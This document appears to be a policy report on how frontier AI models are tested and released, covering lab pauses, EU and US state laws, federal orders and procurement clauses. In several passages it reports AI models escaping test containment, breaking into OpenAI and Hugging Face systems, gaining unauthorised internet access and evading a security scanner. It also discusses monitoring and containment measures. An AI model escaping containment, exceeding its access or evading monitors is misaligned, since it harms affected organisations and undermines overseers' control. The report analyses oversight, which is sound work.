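
| Month | What the company did | Trigger | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software | No end date | Up to $100 million in free use, plus unpublished lost sales |
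| August | OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, to 1 October | A competitive cost, with no figure |
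| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | No incident, but a higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | More than 100 technical staff moved to other work |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The company said its scaling policy had not required this. By September it was selling a more capable model to the public as Fable 5.1, with filters, so the public waited at most about five months for that level of ability. The restriction also brought Anthropic large customers for the model and a reputation for strength in cybersecurity, so it is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than a complete halt would have been.

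OpenAI's rules forced a change in August. On 6 August, its staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines these as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the threshold, which it concluded only on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. It later released the model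 with stronger safeguards.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a separate decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to attack and strengthen its own research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August while staff ran smaller experiments. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Monitoring continues to use this extra computing power after a pause ends, so it is more tempting to cut than a temporary pause.

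OpenAI wrote most of the original framework in December 2023, and told reporters that it was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The threshold had still proved useful because it set out what staff should do immediately after a worrying result, but it didn't provide enough protection for models still in training.

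The incident that led to the September pause tested some of the new measures. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the research model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August the company had announced that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of these, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said the pause that followed put it at a competitive disadvantage.

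Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case of a company waiting without an emergency. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. The current models stayed on sale, so customers lost nothing immediately.

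Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay pushes the next model's release back by the full six weeks, and Anthropic loses the same invented 5% of its revenue to rivals as in the earlier calculation, it will forgo about $390 million.

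The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue during the delay, so developers can probably make up most of the lost time. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it comes from a model of an unobservable future, but a delay in one training run doesn't delay the whole field by the same amount.

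The reassigned staff's work may be worth more than the lost weeks. In six weeks, 100 people working on alignment and security would do about as much work as one person could in 12 years. In an interview with Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted companies to use the time for "serious preventative controls". He also asked for slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, because a company that pauses by choice can resume whenever it wants.

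These episodes show that a company can delay despite competition, even while selling shares, as Anthropic was in November. It's unclear from them how often companies gave in to pressure, since a company has no reason to announce a pause it considered and rejected. In two of the four cases, OpenAI acted after a model had got past its controls.

### Harm before release

An incident in July 2026 illustrates Hobbhahn's objection that public release is no longer the point that matters. During internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so even a strict check before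 public release would not have covered it.

The incident also complicates the case for more testing, because the testing itself did harm. When a model can break out of test environments, testing it for longer is safer only if the environment is strong enough to contain it, so the test's security has to pass a review before the test begins.

Letting staff use a model before release carries its own risks. In July, OpenAI described a new model that worked on long tasks and got around a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable individually. The company's earlier tests had missed the problem. It paused internal deployment, rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into new tests. Internal use is still one of the best sources of evidence for the later decision on release, because the model does real work for weeks while people who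 know how it should behave watch it.

Outsiders also know least about the stage when a company uses a model internally before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers released models but covers models in internal use only in some cases. A model that speeds up a developer's own research is valuable before any customer pays for it, so the company's researchers want it quickly and have no reason to wait for a launch date.

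Amodei has announced a small measure against this. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. That is ten working days, half of the 20 in the European code of practice. Staff can still use the model for other work during the wait.

### OpenAI's three reviews

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes the process in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

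In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping a model in September took two and a half hours, but most of that time passed before anyone gave the order, so a faster system would have helped only a little.

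When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. It also checks how easily people can monitor the model, which is easier if, for instance, the model states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought.

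Before public release, OpenAI adds more tests of alignment and safety, automated attacks on the safeguards and, for its most capable models, outside testing. Reviewers also recheck the warnings from monitoring during internal use. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or decide not to release the model.

The separate reviews match the tests to the danger at each stage. Filters against criminals matter little while only a few researchers can use the model, and containment is no longer possible once millions of customers have it. Earlier reviews also make it less likely that testing will be cut short because it comes last. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues for doing much of the work before the final training run to keep the burden as small as possible. One weakness is that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage but doesn't always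 have to, which makes its review easier to avoid when the company is in a hurry.

OpenAI wants to eventually base these decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with a claim, such as "staff can use this model without it leaking our source code", and divides it into smaller claims. It might argue that the model rarely tries to send code outside, that its permissions block most attempts, and that monitoring catches the rest in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them. With only a list of passed tests, readers have to work out for themselves why those tests should be enough.

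A safety case also requires the developer to state assumptions that a summary of test results can omit. OpenAI uses four layers of protection: alignment, containment, filters and monitoring. If each layer fails to stop one dangerous action in ten, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a shared weakness, such as the model's ability to disguise its aims from tests and monitors, defeats all four layers in one case out of 100, the combined failure rate is about 100 times higher. The developer would need evidence that the failures are independent, which is much harder to collect than evidence about each layer by itself.

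OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of ability.

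The company that wants to continue writes the safety case itself, so the case needs a reviewer with the access and independence to reject it. Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic also plans to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei wants a law to require it. OpenAI lets any employee propose that the company make an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group decides disputed cases. This gives staff who disagree with a decision an alternative to speaking to a reporter.

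### The staff who doubt their own models

Some employees have spoken to reporters anyway. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

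Axios didn't say how many employees were worried, but they were arguing against their own financial interest, since many of them probably own shares whose value depends on new models. The report also fits what the companies had published about the pauses, the July break-in and the failures in internal use.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would protect the public from misuse by customers. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The developer could still use the model to build stronger ones, and customers would have no system card to read or product to test.

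## Laws and government testing before release

Governments can limit a developer's control over releases by requiring it to publish its safety rules, requiring it to test its models, or letting officials block a release. If a developer only has to publish its rules, it can test for just three days unless it promised more. Even a developer that has to test can still sell a model that did badly. California and New York mainly require publication, while the European Union also requires testing. No US or EU law requires official approval before a developer sells a frontier model, but the US government still restricted the newest models of two companies in June 2026.

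| Scheme | Who is covered | Who tests | When, and for how long | Who can stop a release | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission may also test | Before release and afterwards; the Code gives 20 business days as usually enough | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
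| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers (over $500 million in annual revenue in California and New York) | The developer; Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028 | California requires a report by the day of release, with no minimum testing time | No official has to approve a release | Up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York |
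| Federal order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer a model | Government agencies | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | None under the order |
| Hassabis's proposal | Frontier developers | An industry standards body | Before release | The body, if a law gives it that power | Fines or expulsion, if it copies its financial model |
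| Amodei's proposal | Frontier developers | Agencies or testers they license, plus evaluators inside the company | Risk assessments from the start of training; 60 to 90 days before a model may help build better ones | The government, through a set procedure | A blocked release or training run |

### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office could previously engage with developers informally and can now compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The European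 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the same four dangers as the Code of Practice, along with threats to fundamental rights.

The Act sets no minimum testing time. The details are in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, while Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

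The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a developer can be fined just for blocking an evaluation, even if it is based in the US. These powers put officials in a much stronger bargaining position than in the spring, when the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. But the AI Office doesn't have to examine each model before it goes on sale, so a developer that tests badly can still launch its model if officials don't notice.

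The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

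Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so it hasn't accused either of a breach. On that schedule, the investigations would begin about five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Anthropic released two new generations of its public model between September and November, so an inquiry at this pace can lead to penalties for poor testing but will rarely prevent a particular launch.

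It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an unplanned break-in does not easily fit that definition. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over such tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

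If the lawyers are right, the EU can make developers test models before selling them but can't make them run those tests safely. The Act might not cover a research model at all if the developer never intends to sell it, as with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model the developer later sells, because the developer has to assess that model's risks and an escape during testing is evidence about them.

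Political pressure may also affect enforcement. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google under a different law in July, The Next Web reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and has too few resources to do so.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within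 15 days and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises in their own frameworks, but it sets no minimum for testing and doesn't let an official stop a launch. A company that commits in its framework to four weeks of outside testing could break the law by cutting this to one week. But if the company promises only "appropriate" testing, the state would find it very hard to show that a week was too short. The law may therefore discourage precise promises in frameworks that were already vague about when a company would stop.

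Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published its first safety report on the model 22 days later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report by the day of release and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A business buying a model can therefore check on launch day whether outsiders tested it, though it may not learn how long they had.

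New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

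Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only the Illinois law will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in a state law. A yearly audit is a weaker check than a test before each launch. If a developer releases a model every ten weeks, most of its models will already be on sale when the auditor asks how it tested them. But a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep its test plans and record which tests it dropped.

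### When a fine costs less than a delay

Four more weeks of testing would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $260 million, according to the earlier calculation, which assumed that 5% of its revenue would go to a rival in the meantime. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than the cost of three hours of that delay, so a developer would save money by launching early even if it were certain to pay the fine.

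European fines are large enough that they could affect a decision to launch early. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. A manager who cared only about money would wait the four weeks if launching early carried at least a 13% chance of the full fine. The actual maximum would be lower, because the Act uses revenue from the previous financial year and Anthropic has been growing very fast. The Commission would also have to prove that the shorter test broke the rules, which is difficult because the Code gives 20 days only as an example.

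Companies that break these laws risk more than fines. A public finding that a company misled the state about a dangerous model would probably frighten large customers more than a $1 million penalty would. If officials can withdraw a model, its developer could lose all the revenue from it, so the developer may take that power seriously even if officials seldom use it.

### The federal government's voluntary system

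On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Section 3 tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and then design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for government review. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that a leaked earlier version had 90 days. Thirty days include about 21 weekdays, so the agencies would have roughly the European norm if they got the full period and could start on the first day. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

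On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they failed high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

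An insurer that had just moved its claims assistant to Fable 5 would have lost the model for 19 days without warning. It could not have predicted this from any acceptance test, though a company can limit the damage by keeping a second model ready.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The order gave officials no power to require this, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products for failing to satisfy the government, so it had a strong reason to agree.

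Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in October, concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, also argued in June that the order had in effect made approval before release compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and reports that the administration finished it in early August without publishing it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about the framework.

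The secrecy makes the system hard to use as evidence of good testing. A developer can't prepare properly for a standard it hasn't seen, and a customer can't tell whether a model went on sale because it passed, because its maker agreed to restrict it, or because nobody tested it. The agencies may still be running excellent tests, and they have reasons to keep the details of a cyber benchmark from attackers. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider preference for governing by executive discretion over ordinary rules.

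Secrecy also makes the government's motives harder to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models but calls this version of that power arbitrary. It suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic for an older dispute over military uses of Claude, but it does not prove this. Published criteria and a written decision would have let outsiders check whether Fable 5 had failed a safety test.

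The administration's next step was also voluntary. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei stressed that it was only a start.

### An industry regulator for AI

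In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that a US-led standards body test frontier models, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry. It examines brokers, inspects their firms, and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could pay specialists more than a government agency can. It could also rewrite its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, which would be useful because models reach top scores on benchmarks within months. But the companies it supervises would supply much of its money and expertise, so it might go easy on them.

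FINRA gets its power from the government: federal law requires most brokerage firms to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its rules. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked its test results could leave the AI body and launch anyway. Today's agreements with outside evaluators have the same weakness, though leaving a body that all its rivals belonged to would embarrass a developer more than quietly ending a contract.

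Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen would add measurement standards, ways to tell affected people outside the company about failed checks, and a duty for developers to fix the faults testers find. Without that duty, a developer could leave a documented fault in the product.

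Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a narrower, bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports. It would require frontier developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. This would address one of the evaluators' main complaints, which is about access, but access alone wouldn't give them a say in release decisions.

### Amodei's plan

In June, Amodei called for independent testing. Anthropic's framework from that month, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends that each frontier developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would also cover models before they go on sale (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

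Under this plan, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would then carry out mandatory tests. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company and check that its safeguards operate as described. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The clearest difference from what happened to Fable 5 is that the government would have to follow a defined procedure, meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

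Under the plan, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later frontier models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The wait wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model to an insurer in the first week. But it would give evaluators about 43 to 64 weekdays, two or three times the European norm, to study a model before the developer had built its successor with it.

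*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the testing, the embedded evaluators and the power to block. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature, but would still rather a government made those judgements than a company weighing its own profits.

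A dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, shows why it is difficult to judge whether a model is acceptable, even with plenty of data. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others. Using the same data, COMPAS's developer answered that the scores were fair by another measure, calibration across groups (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*). A law that lets officials block an "unacceptable" model needs to settle in advance what they will measure and what result is too dangerous, or a developer's lawyers will argue about the definition after a bad result.

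Lotz reported that Amodei also wants the federal law to serve mainly as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Illinois's audits, for instance, would remain even if Congress required none. Developers would face more than one set of rules, but a weak federal law couldn't override a stronger state one.

### Objections to mandatory testing

Large companies can afford rules that small competitors can't. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would control the rules for their own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals also met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Simple arithmetic supports the critics. If a thorough evaluation costs $2 million, that is 4% of a year's revenue for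 a company taking in $50 million, while Anthropic takes in $2 million in about 15 minutes.

Laws usually limit the burden on small developers by setting revenue thresholds. California and New York both exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from their main duties, though start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. The exemptions also leave a gap, because a small company with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large one. It would be better to base the duty to test on the model's abilities and have a public fund or an industry levy pay for small developers' tests.

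A government power to block releases would mainly affect the companies with the most capable models. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have this power, and it kept asking after losing its two best models for 19 days. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have had good reason to stop asking after that loss.

The objection that governments lack the staff and computing power to test models is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The institute argues that the framework's most important duties can't begin until other things are in place. Congress could order severe-risk evaluations now, for example, and have nobody ready to perform them.

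Government testing would need a modest number of people. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need a full evaluation, and each evaluation takes ten people 40 working days, half for the tests and half for preparation and follow-up. That makes 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 full-time staff. At $300,000 each, they would cost around $16 million a year, which is more than the US center's entire $10 million budget but only about two hours of Anthropic's revenue. Congress could easily afford this, but recruitment may be harder, since the same specialists can earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

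Computing power is a smaller obstacle if the law requires developers to supply it, as they would for evaluators working inside the company. Licensed private testers could supply more staff, but a tester that a developer chooses and pays will want to be hired again. An agency could instead assign the testers and pay them from a levy on all developers. The EU has begun to work on who should qualify, and its AI Office has published a report from a workshop on evaluators' skills and independence.

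A fixed testing period will also be the wrong length for many models. Thirty days may be too short for a model with a kind of ability nobody has tested before, but it is longer than the interval between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Customers would also have to wait thirty days for a minor correction.

The law can make the length of the testing period depend on how much the model has changed. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to significantly more capable models, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The European Code already allows lighter treatment for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. But a developer in a hurry will tend to tell the regulator that its model is a minor update, even while telling customers it is a breakthrough. A short screening test by an outsider would make it harder to understate the change. For new kinds of danger, the law could give evaluators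 at least 20 business days and let them request more time by giving reasons, which the agency would publish.

Even a long testing period will miss some problems. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems appear only after release, as users find new purposes for them and the systems around them change. They want auditors to keep checking released systems against stated limits, such as how often a system may break a safety rule. These audits would complement testing before release but couldn't replace it, because a developer has to correct a released model quickly, without time to retrain it fully, and a criminal may have used the model before the auditor finds the fault.

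The last objection is that firms in other countries may not wait. Axios reported that American developers and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, because Chinese models with downloadable weights are closing the gap. Stratfor warned that the restrictions in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

How much the rules would shrink a lead depends on what they delay. Suppose a developer finishes a model every ten weeks and tests each for four weeks while its researchers begin the next. Customers then get every model, from the first to the tenth, four weeks later than they otherwise would. A ban on using new models for research can cause delays that accumulate, because each generation helps to build the next. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI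 research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are uncertain medians from a forecasting model that generously assumes the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as controls on chip sales. On that view, the American lead seems long enough to allow four weeks of testing. Lifland agrees that domestic rules would help but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is much longer than the American lead, Lifland thinks it would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the whole industry must slow down, but both positions are compatible with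 testing each model for a month before release.

Some rules can also reach foreign companies. The AI Act applies to any developer that sells a covered model in the EU, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has to meet the same testing duties as OpenAI. Musk has suggested that American and leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. More than 20 countries have backed a plan, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to regulate, because a regulator can order a company to stop distributing one but can't recall the copies that people already have.

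## Purchasing rules, insurance and liability

Even where no law requires testing, a buyer can withhold payment from a company that skips it, an insurer can raise the company's premium or refuse cover, and a court can award damages against it. These losses have to be large to matter, because a four-week delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $260 million by the earlier calculation.

### Terms a buyer can demand

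The insurer that wants a claims assistant could ask for six terms when it signs or renews its contract.

| Term | Wording that the buyer can check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Names the exact version sold and lists any changes made after the tests | The supplier can leave out tests it never published |
| Outside testing | Gives the evaluator's name, working days and kind of access | Twenty days on a capped connection may achieve little |
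| Notice of changes | Gives access to the new version at least 30 days before the old one ends | The supplier decides which changes are big enough to count |
| Incident reports | Sets a deadline in days and covers incidents during testing and internal use | A supplier that monitors badly has little to report |
| Return to an earlier version | Keeps the old version available for 90 days after a switch | The old version may lack a safety fix |
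| Release date | Starts payment only when the agreed test results arrive | The supplier can still launch for everyone else |

The last term corrects a problem buyers can create themselves. If a contract sets a 1 March deadline for a new model and penalises lateness, the supplier has a reason to cut the tests. A deadline of "four weeks after the evaluator receives the final version" removes that reason.

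### What the US government asks for

Federal rules on buying AI are based on memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum covers contracts from requests for bids issued since 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says agencies must include terms on pre-award testing and performance checks. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

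The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, turned these general aims into a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause lets the government run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those customers accept by clicking a button, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

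Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new one alongside the old, though this does not guarantee access. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports minimum periods of 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The 30-day period is roughly the European norm for testing before release. The window costs the developer little, because the agency keeps using the old model in the meantime and other customers can already buy the new one.

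The clause's rule on harmful changes is weaker. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially degrades a model's performance or weakens its safeguards, but Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that rarely tests its product will therefore have little to report. The agency's own tests partly make up for this, since the contractor must make best efforts to let the agency test the system its staff use.

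Many contractors don't control the model they sell. If the model's developer retires it, the contractor need only pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, which discusses an earlier draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under that draft, the company would have had to answer for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it bought access under a click-through agreement it couldn't negotiate. The final version calls for contractors to make "best efforts" to vet their suppliers, which is fairer to the small company but puts less pressure on the developer.

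All these terms protect the government's own work. As Will, Wiley and Zava describe the clause, it does not require a developer to disclose how long outsiders tested a model for dangerous abilities before its release. A federal agency could ask for this information in its requests for bids without waiting for Congress.

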